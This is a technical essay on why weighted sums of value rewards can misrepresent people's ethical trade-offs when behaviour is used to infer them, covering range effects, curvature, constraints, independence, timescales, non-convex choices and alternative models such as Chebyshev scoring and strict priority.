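When values are rescaled, the weight on each should grow in proportion to the range of outcomes it covers. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects such results on an index that is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. Von Nitzsch and Weber's subjects averaged 0.34. The amount of adjustment depends heavily on how people are asked. In experiments that Fischer reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), the index was only 0.12 when people were asked directly about importance, 0.62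 when they were asked how much a swing from worst to best would matter, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they were asked about explicit trade-offs.

Monat shows how this can lead to a bad decision. A car buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On a scale from 0 to 10 that covers only these cars, the cheapest scores 10 on price and the most expensive scores 0, although they differ by only $200. The table shows the total scores under Monat's three sets of weights.

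| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weights | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Partly adjusted (index 0.62) | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Fully adjusted | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The Accord is by far the best car on everything except price, yet the Cavalier wins easily with the stated weights and narrowly with the partly adjusted ones. A slightly larger adjustment would put the Accord ahead. Monat recommends keeping people's importance weights as they are and changing the scales, setting the end points from the buyer's whole experience of prices rather than from the three cars on offer.

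Even trade-off questions can distort the weights they are used to estimate. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) asked 336 people about choosing an apartment. The resulting weights depended on whether the questions traded the other attributes against the most important one or the least important one. Using both as reference points reduced the bias.

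Inferring weights from behaviour avoids these errors because nobody has to state a weight. But the errors return when researchers use stated weights to judge whether the inferred ones are accurate. *Promptable Behaviors*, for instance, compared its inferred weights with weights set by experts. Some of the mismatch could arise because the experts were thinking about importance in general, while the robot's behaviour reflected the amounts at stake in the simulated houses.

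### A constant exchange rate

A weighted sum fixes the trade-off between two values at $w_1/w_2$, however much of each there already is, so the tenth unit of safety makes up for the same loss of comfort as the first. With an additive utility $v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2)$, the trade-off is $v_1'(x_1)/v_2'(x_2)$, which can change as the amounts change. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate this with a consultant looking for an office. If 70% of clients live near the office, the consultant would accept 5 more minutes of commuting to raise that share by 8 percentage points. Starting from 78%, the consultant would accept another 5 minutes only for a 10-point increase.

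A care home has to trade residents' safety against their freedom. Suppose its director judges policies by $6\sqrt{S} + F$, where $S$ is safety and $F$ is freedom. When safety is at 1, a small improvement in it is worth 3 times as much as an equal improvement in freedom. When safety is at 9, the two are worth the same. An observer who fits a weighted sum to the director's small decisions will therefore find weights on safety and freedom of (0.75, 0.25) when safety is at 1 and (0.5, 0.5) when it is at 9, even though the director's priorities are the same in both cases.

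Calculus supplies a partial defence, because any smooth curve looks straight from close up. For small changes $\Delta_i$ from the current situation,

$$U(x + \Delta) \approx U(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta_i,$$

and the slopes serve as weights. In the safe home, one more unit of safety is worth 0.97 to the director, and the linear model puts it at 1. The approximation fails for large changes. If safety fell from 9 to 1, the director would count a loss of 12, but the weights learned in the safe home give a loss of only 8. Weights inferred from ordinary days can therefore understate a disaster by a third, which is a serious weakness in software that might face one.

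The economist John Harsanyi offered a more principled argument for straight lines in 1955. His theorem was about combining the utilities of different people, but Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a close parallel holds for separate rewards. A coin toss between a policy with 20 units of safety and no freedom and a policy with the reverse yields 10 of each on average. If the director cares only about expected totals, the coin toss is as good as a balanced policy that yields 10 of each for certain. If the director also ranks gambles by expected utility, the balanced policy must have the average utility of the two extremes. Curved functions generally violate this. With $\sqrt{S} + \sqrt{F}$, the extremes average 4.47 and the balanced policy scores 6.32.

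Anyone who prefers the balanced policy must therefore reject one of the premises, and the weak one is that only expected totals matter. That premise is reasonable if the safety score already measures how much each amount of safety is worth. But if the score only counts accidents prevented, the argument doesn't justify valuing the tenth as much as the first.

### Full compensation

If $w_j$ is not zero, a gain of $(w_i/w_j)L$ on value $j$ makes up for a loss of $L$ on value $i$ in the weighted sum, however large $L$ is. Bouyssou and Pirlot consider a firm that can invest in software or in cocaine. If gains can always compensate for losses in this way, a sufficiently profitable cocaine business would be as acceptable to the firm as the software business, however much it damaged the firm's reputation.

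Additive utility does not have this consequence if the curves level off. Suppose that profit can never add more than 10 to the firm's utility and that dealing in cocaine subtracts 20. Then no amount of profit makes up for dealing in cocaine, even though the firm still adds its scores. A straight line with a positive slope never levels off, so the linear model cannot represent such a limit when profits are unlimited.

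People seem to differ on whether a value can set limits on trade-offs. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) is an interview study about who should receive a donated kidney. Ten participants gave reasons that favoured the patients who would gain most from the organ, and most participants combined several such considerations. A weighted sum can handle reasons of this kind. But some participants treated fairness as a moral constraint, while others treated it as one flexible factor among several. A method that gives everyone a fairness weight treats fairness as a flexible factor for both groups.

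The fitted weight can be dangerous for someone who has a constraint. Suppose a person who would never lie for money has refused offers of up to 1,000 euros to lie. The data show only that the weight against a lie is worth at least 1,000 euros. If the search for a weight happens to stop at 1,500 euros, software acting for this person will lie for 2,000.

One reply is that many values that seem absolute actually have large but finite weights. People who say that no convenience is worth a life still drive to the shops, which slightly endangers others. This reply is persuasive for small risks of harm but less so for acts such as lying, where the person decides whether to do it at all. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defend the assumption more modestly, saying that it covers people who rank one value above another but will still give up a little of the first for a lot of the second.

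In practice, if a task limits how much anyone can gain, a large enough weight rules out the forbidden act as effectively as a constraint would, as with the judge in Emergency who put people strictly before the extinguisher. Designers then have to recheck the weight whenever the possible gains grow. If they already know the constraint, they can avoid this by removing the forbidden actions from the task and using weights only for what remains.

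### Independence from other values

In a weighted sum, the trade-off between two values does not depend on the level of a third. When two options are equal on value 3, the term $w_3 x_3$ adds the same amount to both sums and cancels, whatever its size. Decision analysts call the general condition mutual preferential independence, and *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* lists it among the most widely used assumptions in building utility functions. Replacing $w_3 x_3$ with a curved value function $v_3(x_3)$ does not relax the condition, because that term cancels too.

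*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple example of preferences that a weighted sum can't represent. A tenant prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 when the rent is £500, but prefers the beach flat when the rent is £400.

An ethical example is a sensor that a care home could install in a resident's bedroom. The resident has 3 units of safety and 1 of privacy with the sensor, and 1 of safety and 3 of privacy without it. The resident wants the sensor if residents control the recordings and rejects it if the management does. Autonomy is high in the first case and low in the second, but in each case it is the same with or without the sensor. The weighted sums therefore differ by $2w_{\text{safety}} - 2w_{\text{privacy}}$ in both cases, so the model must recommend the sensor in both or in neither.

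Concern for equality violates the condition as well. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who cares about the pleasure of four friends and likes them to be equally happy. This person prefers pleasure levels of (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), but (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2). Whether they prefer the fourth friend to have 2 or 8 therefore depends on the other friends' levels. If a method gives each stakeholder a separate reward, no weights on those rewards can express a preference for equality between stakeholders.

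Many decision analysts would instead blame the list of values. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, several authors hold that when independence fails, the cause is almost always poorly structured attributes. This explanation is plausible for the sensor example. A sensor whose recordings the resident controls arguably takes away less privacy, so a privacy reward that accounted for this control would score the two situations differently, and ordinary weights would then fit both choices. In the example of the four friends, the observer could add equality as a fifth value.

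Adding a new value to account for an awkward preference becomes less convincing the more often we do it. Ten yes-or-no values have 1,024 possible combinations, and additive utility needs at most 20 numbers to rank them, two for each value. If we add a value for every awkward preference, each combination can end up with its own value, and additivity then explains nothing because any preferences would fit. The standard theorems also assume that every combination of levels is possible, but equality cannot vary while the four friends' pleasures stay fixed. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that results without this assumption are hard to obtain.

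*Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (Keeney, 1971) derives more general utility functions that include the additive one as a special case. These functions require more judgements from the person, and an observer who fixes the list of values before collecting any behaviour may not discover that the more general functions are needed.

### Additivity over time

The total for a value is the sum of its rewards at each step. Without discounting, reordering the rewards doesn't change the total, so it doesn't depend on when harms occur or how close together they are. If staff wake a resident for safety checks on seven nights, the comfort total is the same whether the nights are consecutive or a week apart, although seven consecutive nights could leave the resident exhausted.

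Preferences for variety cause the same difficulty. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a diner who likes pizza more than steak, but for whom the value of tomorrow's meal depends on today's. The diner would rather have steak tomorrow after pizza today, and pizza tomorrow after steak today.

The usual formula applies the same discount factor to all values, so a delay reduces the importance of each in the same proportion. But a person might care less about comfort the further away it is, yet care about safety next year as much as safety today. If their discount factor for comfort is 0.9 per step and they do not discount safety, comfort ten steps ahead counts for 35% of what it counts for now. The exchange rate between comfort and safety then changes with the delay, which fixed weights and a common discount factor cannot represent.

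Some philosophers argue that rationality requires a constant discount rate. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates why with a person who prefers 10 units of pleasure today to 11 tomorrow, but prefers 11 units in five days to 10 in four days. If the person's attitude to delay stays the same, in four days they will want the 10 units immediately, contrary to their earlier preference. A constant rate prevents such conflicts. But this argument is about how people ought to choose, while an observer who infers weights has to model how people do choose, and studies find that these conflicts are common.

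For the resident and the diner, the usual fix is to include the relevant history in the state. If the state records whether staff woke the resident last night, the comfort reward can penalize a second night in a row more than the first, and the preferences are additive again. Each extra night recorded separately doubles the number of states, so the fix works best when a short history is enough.

### Absorbing curvature into the value rewards

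Defenders of the linear form can answer the objection that exchange rates vary in the same way. If driving 20 km/h over the limit is four times as bad as driving 10 km/h over it, the designer can define the safety reward as minus the square of the excess speed. The weight then multiplies a score that already reflects this nonlinear increase. Bouyssou and Pirlot defend additive models similarly, since analysts choose the value functions so that the scores can be added.

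This works when the curvature applies within a single step, but not when it applies to the total. Suppose that at each of four steps an agent can gain one unit of safety or one unit of freedom, and that its user judges the result by $\sqrt{S} + \sqrt{F}$, where $S$ and $F$ are now the final totals. Two units of each score 2.83, while four units of either score only 2. After two units of safety, a third would add 0.32 and the first unit of freedom would add 1. The best choice therefore depends on what the agent has already gained, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot account for those gains unless the state records them. Vamplew and colleagues therefore stress that a non-linear utility function must apply to the accumulated totals rather than to the reward at each step.

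Skalse and Abate proved in general that if a person ranks all policies by their expected totals for each value, a single reward function on the same states and actions can reproduce that ranking only if some weighted sum of the value rewards does too. They also found that such a reward function cannot express the usual forms of risk aversion. For example, someone may prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, but maximizing the expected total favors the gamble, which has an expected total of 5.5.

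Their result concerns the ranking of all policies, which is a strict standard. If the aim is only to make one policy come out best, some reward will do it whenever that policy always takes the same action in the same state. This is enough for imitation, but it helps little in describing a person's priorities, because those priorities also determine how the person ranks the policies they did not choose.

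Enlarging the state removes the obstacle. Let $c_t$ be the undiscounted total reward for one value so far, and $r_t$ the next reward for that value. If the state includes $c_t$, the designer can set the new reward to $g(c_t + r_t) - g(c_t)$, where $g$ is the curve. Over a trajectory the intermediate terms cancel and leave $g(\text{final total}) - g(0)$, which is what the person cares about. However, this makes the problem much larger. The Firefighters simulation has 1,200 states, but would have about 3.1 million if the running total of each of its two values could take just 51 levels. The designer must also know $g$ beforehand, or learn it from the same behaviour used to recover the weights.

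### The same weights in every context

Methods that recover one set of weights assume that the weights are the same in every state. Many ethical judgements seem to violate this assumption. A doctor who softens the truth about a colleague's cooking may refuse to soften a diagnosis. If the two situations offer the same amounts of honesty and kindness, no single pair of weights explains both choices.

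Priorities may change even when the situation stays the same. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports experiments in which participants saw pairs of kidney patients who differed in features such as age, behaviour and number of dependents, and decided who should get the only available kidney. Models trained on the same participant's choices from different sessions made significantly different predictions. The paper suggests that people may change how they decide from one session to the next. It is less clear that their underlying values change, because a choice between patients also depends on beliefs. Someone might give age more weight in a later session because they have come to think that younger patients benefit more from a transplant.

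Weights can also appear to change because a value is badly defined. A driver who seems to care more about fuel in crowded areas may care about how many people breathe the fumes. If the sustainability reward counted exposure instead of litres, one weight might fit everywhere. The observer can test this by estimating the weights separately in each context, before and after redefining the reward, and checking whether the estimates move closer together. In the care home director's case, they would stay apart because the difference comes from a curved value function.

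The main argument for assuming constant weights is that without them, we could learn nothing about one setting from behaviour in another. This is a good reason to try the assumption first, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true, and an observer with data from only one setting cannot check it.

### How much data a richer model needs

People can also feasibly answer enough questions to fit a linear utility. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) support this with a proof and a user study in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They proved that if utilities are only required not to fall when an objective improves, the information needed to find the best outcome for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. For linear utilities, the number of comparisons the best methods need grows only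 slightly faster than the number of objectives.

Zilberstein and colleagues argue that the usual question, which of two patients should get the organ, confuses means with ends. Their participants instead compared hypothetical results of a whole system for allocating donor hearts, with objectives such as survival after a transplant, deaths on the waiting list and equity. About 40 comparisons per participant were enough to fit the weights. When they gave large language models the participants' answers and written explanations, none of the models predicted choices more accurately than the linear utilities did.

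This is the best evidence so far that a weighted sum can describe real people's ethical trade-offs about as well as a much more flexible predictor. It does not directly test the separate assumptions, since a language model may fail to capture a nonlinearity or a constraint. The policy results are weaker support because they use the linear utility as the measure of success. Judged by the participants' combined weights, the current US allocation policy achieves 66% of the best possible result in hindsight, and the optimized policy achieves 95%.

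The proof also allows models between a weighted sum and an arbitrary function. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a common compromise, in which the analyst approximates each curved value function with a few straight pieces. Ten values with four pieces each require estimating 40 numbers instead of 10 weights. This takes more answers, but the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of values, and the model can give the tenth unit of safety less value than the first.

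## Choices that no set of weights explains, and other models

Suppose a care home can follow one of three policies during a resident's stay. The strict policy yields 10 units of safety and 0 of freedom, the open policy yields 0 of safety and 10 of freedom, and the balanced policy yields 4 of each. The director always chooses the balanced policy. Many people would do the same, but no weights on safety and freedom make it the best choice.

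With a weight of $w$ on safety and $1-w$ on freedom, the strict policy scores $10w$, the open policy scores $10(1-w)$ and the balanced policy scores 4. The balanced policy does at least as well as the strict one only if $w$ is at most 0.4, and at least as well as the open one only if $w$ is at least 0.6, so no weight makes it the best of the three. This is still true if the weights don't have to sum to one, because scaling both weights multiplies all three scores by the same factor.

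### What maximum-entropy IRL reports

Maximum-entropy IRL returns an answer anyway. At weights of zero, the model gives each policy the same probability and predicts an average of 4.67 on each value. The director gets 4 on each, so the gradient is −0.67 for both weights and the search lowers them. At (−1, −1) the balanced policy has a probability of 79%, and at (−2, −2) it has 96%. Lower weights always fit better, so the search never settles. The result depends on which weights the observer allows:

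| Restriction on the weights | Best-fitting weights | Probability of the balanced policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both fall towards minus infinity | Approaches 100% |
| No negative weights | (0, 0) | 33% |
| No negative weights, sum of one | (0.5, 0.5) | 16% |

The negative weights describe someone who dislikes both safety and freedom, and who picks the balanced policy because it delivers the least in total, 8 units instead of 10. The zero weights describe someone who cares about neither and chooses at random. Under the equal weights, the extremes score 5 and the balanced policy scores 4. The policy the director always picks is therefore the least likely of the three, even though equal weights look like a sensible finding about a director who values both equally. Assuming a more careful director makes the fit worse. With a sharpness $\beta$ of 2, the balanced policy's probability falls from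 16% to 6%.

Rescaling the weights after the search corrects for a wrong noise level in other cases, but here it would hide the failure. Dividing the weights (−2, −2) by their sum, −4, gives (0.5, 0.5), which reverses the ranking. An observer should therefore check the signs before rescaling and compare the predicted frequencies with the observed ones. The failure is easier to see with Wasserstein IRL, because the average shortfall it minimizes cannot drop below 1 in this example. More records of the same choice would not change any of these results.

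### Why a weighted sum skips the middle

On a graph with safety on one axis and freedom on the other, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximizing the sum means moving that line as far outwards as it can go while still touching an available point. The line from the strict policy to the open one passes through (5, 5), and the balanced policy lies behind it at (4, 4). Whatever the weights, at least one of the two extremes therefore has a higher weighted sum than the balanced policy. If the balanced policy yielded 6 of each instead, it would lie beyond the line and be the best choice for any safety weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

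Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for the general rule that weighted sums find points on every part of the Pareto front only if the front is convex, with no dents of this kind. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, made the same case for reinforcement learning and supplied three test problems with known fronts.

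The option a real person prefers can easily lie in a dent. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a mine owner who can send equipment to a site rich in one mineral, a site rich in another, or a poorer site with some of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If that site lies in a dent, the preference implies a non-linear rule, even if the owner is unaware of it.

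### Tossing a coin between the extremes

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the director is mistaken. Tossing a coin for each resident, and using the strict policy on heads and the open policy on tails, gives an average of 5 units of each value, which is more of each than the balanced policy gives.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* that this reply works in general. Their proof covers tasks that have finitely many states and actions and continue indefinitely with discounting. If policies can choose actions at random, the expected value totals they can achieve form a convex set, so every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some non-negative weights. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets had irregular shapes.

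Still, no set of weights makes the coin toss the only best policy. At equal weights it ties with both extremes and every other mixture of them, and at a safety weight of 0.51 the strict policy is the only best choice. If an observer assumed that directors choose perfectly, a director who was strict with 90% of residents would therefore appear to have the same equal weights as one who tossed a fair coin. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that most Pareto-optimal policies involve chance and that algorithms based on weighted sums rarely find them. They add a small reward for varying the actions, which makes the best policy change smoothly with the weights.

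The home doesn't need to choose at random if it can change policy during a stay. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a 1982 example by White in which alternating between two one-sided actions beats always taking a compromise. If the care home's figures applied to each week, alternating strict and open weeks would beat the balanced policy on both values whenever the weekly discount factor was above 2/3.

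### Averages and individual outcomes

A coin toss gives half the residents safety without freedom and the other half freedom without safety, so no resident experiences the average. A director who wants each stay to be balanced has a good reason to refuse the coin toss, even though it improves the averages for both values.

Two criteria capture this difference. Let $G$ be the list of value totals in one trajectory and $u$ the function that turns such a list into a utility. The criteria are

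$$u(\mathbb{E}[G]) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[u(G)].$$

The utility of expected returns, on the left, averages the outcomes before judging them. The expected utility of returns, on the right, judges each outcome and then averages the judgements. The two agree whenever $u$ is a weighted sum. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* shows how they come apart when $u$ multiplies the two totals. In the care home, that rule gives:

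| | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced policy | 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 |
| Coin toss between strict and open | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0 |

The survey recommends the utility of expected returns when one user uses a policy many times and the results accumulate. It recommends the expected utility when each run serves a different person or happens only once, as with a patient's treatment. A care home that chooses a policy for each new resident is an example of the second case.

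The director's choice is therefore evidence of concern for individual outcomes, provided that the director knew about the coin toss and considered it acceptable. An observer can check this by explicitly offering the coin toss. If the director accepts, a weighted sum may still describe the director's choices.

Inferring a non-linear utility over individual outcomes is harder than inferring weights. Hayes and colleagues explain that such a utility does not split into a part for the immediate reward and a part for future rewards, so the Bellman equation, which value iteration is based on, no longer holds. Soft value iteration, which predicts behaviour during weight learning, needs the same split. The observer can restore the split by recording running totals of the rewards in the state, but must then solve a much larger problem after every new guess at the utility.

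A record without running totals can also make a consistent person look erratic. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives an example in which the utility is the smaller of two totals and the agent can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If the totals so far are (3, 3), adding (4, 4) is better, because the smaller total becomes 7 instead of 3. If they are (5, 0), adding (0, 5) is better, because the smaller total becomes 5 instead of 4. An observer who saw only the current state would see opposite choices in the same state and probably treat them as noise.

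### Harm on more than one timescale

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) adds a third criterion, which applies the utility to the rewards at each step and then adds up the results. It suits harms that happen in a single moment. For example, a hard collision can injure someone in a car, but many gentle bumps don't add up to a hard collision.

Mertens and colleagues argue that one decision can involve several timescales. They give the example of a manager who assigns three workers to three toxic tasks each day for a month. The most skilled worker absorbs an average of 17.5 units a day on the worst task. This is below 25, where the curve for immediate harm is steepest, but it adds up to 525 over 30 days, well above the 400 where the curve for monthly harm is steepest. If the second worker takes over on some days, they absorb 28 units on each of those days, which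 is above 25. Mertens and colleagues found that each of the three criteria led to a different schedule, and that considering all three together led to yet another.

A manager who weighted the workers' doses equally would always send the most skilled worker to the worst task, because that minimizes the total dose. If the manager instead rotated the workers to limit their monthly doses, the manager's priorities would seem to change from day to day to an observer using a weighted sum. The observer would need to know both the period over which the manager limits doses and how harm depends on dose, and several combinations of the two might fit the same schedule.

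### What a single reward cannot express

Replacing the named values with a single fitted reward function doesn't solve the problem, because that function can reproduce the director's choice but generally can't reproduce how the director ranks the other policies.

Skalse and Abate examined four rules for ranking policies by their expected totals:

- **Strict priority** compares policies on the most important value and uses the next one only to break ties.
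- **Worst case** ranks policies by their lowest total.
- **Counting targets** ranks policies by how many values reach a set level.
- **A limit** maximizes one value among the policies that reach a set level on another.

Their theorem on weighted sums implies that no single Markovian reward (one that depends only on the current state and action) can rank all policies as any of these rules does, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

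Some values also depend on what could have happened. A home may respect residents' freedom by making sure they can always leave, even if nobody does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. They proved that an ordinary reward can replace a modal one in any one environment, but that none works in all environments unless the modal condition makes no real difference. A freedom reward that counted actual departures would give the same score to a locked home and an unlocked home where everyone chose to stay. An observer could correct the reward for one building, but the same correction might be wrong for another.

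### Rules that can select the balanced policy

Most research on non-linear rules starts with a known rule and looks for a good policy. Some work goes in the opposite direction and learns from behaviour without assuming a single Markovian reward, but Skalse and Abate describe it as quite limited. The table shows what we could infer from the director's choice under each rule, assuming that the director judges individual outcomes.

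| Model | When it selects the balanced policy | What an observer must learn for $n$ values |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Never | $n-1$ weights |
| Weighted sum of totals raised to a power $p$ | If the larger weight is at most $0.4^p$ | $n-1$ weights and $p$ |
| Largest weighted shortfall from (10, 10) | If the larger weight is at most 0.625 | $n-1$ weights and a reference point |
| Weights that vary between $k$ contexts | Never | $k(n-1)$ weights |
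| One value maximized within limits on the others | If the limit is above 0 and at most 4 | $n-1$ limits and the value to maximize |
| Strict priority | Never | An order of the values |

A **curved utility** with a power $p$ below 1 makes each additional unit worth less than the one before. With equal weights, the balanced policy scores highest if $p$ is below about 0.76. At $p = 0.5$, it scores highest for any safety weight between 0.37 and 0.63, and at $p = 0.25$, for any between 0.21 and 0.79. A single choice of the balanced policy therefore restricts $p$ and the weights jointly, and the observer needs other choices to separate them. *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design* (2005) describes the general connection between how strongly a scoring function curves and which Pareto-optimal designs it can select.

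Using the same power for both values adds only one unknown, so fitting the model may not require many more answers. But the search for the best fit may no longer be guaranteed to avoid stopping at a poor solution. The weights also become harder to interpret, because the exchange rate between the values now changes with their amounts. The director would learn more from a graph of the trade-off than from the two weights.

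**Worst-case scoring.** The Chebyshev function scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from a reference point, such as the best possible result on each value. A small extra term makes an improvement on any value count. The function can select any Pareto-optimal policy, so the model fits any single sensible choice and is hard to refute. The weights also depend on the reference point. Moving it from (10, 10) to (20, 20) narrows the range of safety weights that explain the director's choice from 0.375–0.625 to 0.44–0.56.

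The forward problem is manageable in theory. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a learning algorithm based on this function can come within $\epsilon$ of a policy that no small change improves on every objective, using on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. But in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared algorithms in small discrete environments and concluded that scalarization functions often approximate the Pareto front poorly.

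A worst-case rule explains the director's choice only if it applies to each outcome. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to expected totals instead, and shows that the problem can be solved by finding the right weights for an ordinary weighted sum. In the care home, these weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the solution is the coin toss, because the lower of its two expected totals is 5, compared with 4 for the balanced policy.

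Similar functions can express fairness. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) uses curved welfare functions to train a set of policies that treat the objectives fairly for users with different preferences. But comparing the lowest total with the others makes sense only if the values are measured in comparable units, and the director's choice cannot show whether 4 units of safety matter as much as 4 units of freedom.

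**Weights that depend on context** can describe a director who is strict with frail residents and open with healthy ones. They cannot explain the balanced choice, because each decision still uses one set of weights and no set leads to that choice.

In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) simulated a traffic light with such weights. When its only objective was to minimize stops, the controller gave one road a permanent green light and the other a permanent red. In their alternative, approaching drivers vote every five seconds on which objective matters most, and the votes set the weights. Under proportional voting, if 6 of 10 drivers vote for fewer stops, that objective gets a weight of 0.6. The weights change as different drivers arrive, even though each driver's preference stays the same.

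The weights are easy to read here because they come directly from votes. An observer who had to infer them from the light's behaviour would need enough data for each context and a way to decide where one context ends and the next begins. A model with too many contexts would fit almost any inconsistency and predict very little.

**Limits on a value.** The director may be maximizing freedom while requiring a minimum of safety, or maximizing safety while requiring a minimum of freedom. If the minimum is above 0 and at most 4, both rules select the balanced policy, although their priorities are opposite. A choice between (4, 7) and (7, 4) would show which rule the director follows, because both options meet the minimum and each rule selects a different one. A learned limit is easier to explain to a user than a curve. These limits apply to totals, unlike the forbidden states in constraint inference.

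With limits, however, small errors can cause large losses. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two actions that score (10, 5) and (8.5, 6), and a minimum on the first objective that only the first action meets. If the agent overestimates 8.5 by half a unit, the second action appears to meet the minimum too, and the agent prefers it for its higher second score. After a penalty of 100 for missing the minimum, the second action is really worth −94, compared with 5 for the first. With a weighted sum, the loss could not have exceeded the weighted error.

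In one version of a small test problem, Ding and colleagues' agent settled on the best policy in only 10 of 20 runs with a constant learning rate, but in all 20 when the rate gradually fell. An observer who retrains an agent for every guess at a limit could mistake this instability for evidence about the limit.

**Strict priority.** A director who put safety first would choose the strict policy, and one who put freedom first would choose the open policy, so the balanced choice rules out both orders. This makes strict priority the easiest of these models to refute. Its result, an order of values, is also the easiest to read and can take little data to find. Ten values have about 3.6 million possible orders, but well-chosen yes-or-no questions could in principle identify the right one with as few as 22 answers. However, an order doesn't show how much of one value a person would give up for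 another, and the model doesn't fit anyone who makes such a sacrifice.

### When a person does not rank the options

The director might also consider the three policies incomparable and pick the balanced one because a resident is arriving and someone has to decide. A demonstration records only the choice, so this pick would look the same as a firm preference for the balanced policy.

Drago and colleagues let people answer "incomparable" and distinguish two reasons for that answer. The first is that the question is unclear or the person is confused. The second is that the person sees a real conflict between objectives. Existing methods usually discard these answers without determining which reason applies. For the second kind, decision theorists replace the single utility with a list of utilities, and infer a clear preference only when one option is at least as good on all of them and better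 on at least one.

Under that rule, the director has no clear preference between any two of the three policies. Drago and colleagues' probabilistic model makes similar predictions if its utilities are the value totals. The balanced policy's totals are 6 lower on safety and 4 higher on freedom than the strict policy's. With a conflict sensitivity of 0.5, a score of 1 for "equally good" and no added tendency to decline, the model predicts "incomparable" 86% of the time. It also predicts a clear preference for the strict policy about seven times as often as one for the balanced policy, because it still adds up the differences. The model can therefore explain a director who often declines to answer, but not one who firmly prefers balance.

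A small improvement to one option can help an observer distinguish incomparability from indifference. If the director considers the strict and balanced policies equally good, raising the safety of the strict policy from 10 to 10.5 should make the director prefer it. If the policies are incomparable, the director may still prefer neither.

Incomplete preferences more accurately reflect what people can judge, but they leave software with a set of acceptable policies and no rule for choosing among them. The observer also needs to know how many objectives the person has in mind. Drago and colleagues suggest that an observer could estimate this by fitting models with different numbers of objectives and checking how well each predicts answers not used in the fit. Finding the smallest number of objectives that exactly represents a given set of incomplete preferences is NP-hard, so no known algorithm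 is fast in all large cases.

### Testing a weighted sum against a rival

Predicting unused answers is also a good way to compare a weighted sum with any of its rivals. A more flexible model usually fits the choices used for training at least as well. The sum of powers, for example, includes the weighted sum as the case where $p$ is 1. A fair comparison would proceed as follows:

1. Collect choices from many different menus of options, and set some menus aside completely. If the same menu appears in both parts, a model can succeed by repeating what it has seen.
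2. Fit both models to the remaining choices, and let each have its own level of choice noise.
3. Calculate the average log-probability that each model gives to the choices from the menus set aside, and compare both with random guessing.
4. Repeat the procedure with other menus set aside, to see whether the same model keeps winning.

The comparison with guessing matters because noise can mask a weighted sum's poor fit. On the director's original menu, a weighted sum with equal weights gives the observed choice a probability of 16%, which is worse than guessing. If the observer also fits the noise level, the model can reach 33% by treating the director as completely random. A sum of square roots with equal weights gives 43% at the usual noise level, and more if the director's choices are less noisy.

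The menus should include some for which the models predict different choices. The table shows what four models predict for a person who treats the two values symmetrically. The last model is a habit of always picking the middle option.

| Menu | Equal weights | Sum of square roots | Lowest total | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), (4, 4), (0, 10) | An extreme | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| (20, 10), (14, 14), (10, 20) | An extreme | An extreme | Middle | Middle |
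| (10, 5), (4, 4), (5, 10) | An extreme | An extreme | An extreme | Middle |

The second menu adds 10 units of each value to every option in the first. A weighted sum must rank the options the same way in both menus, but the square roots flatten enough at higher totals that the extreme options score highest in the second. In the third menu, the middle option is worse than the others on both values, so an agent would choose it only out of habit.

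On a menu of (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10), all four models select (6, 6). A weighted sum could perfectly predict thousands of choices from menus like this one and still be wrong about how the director chooses.
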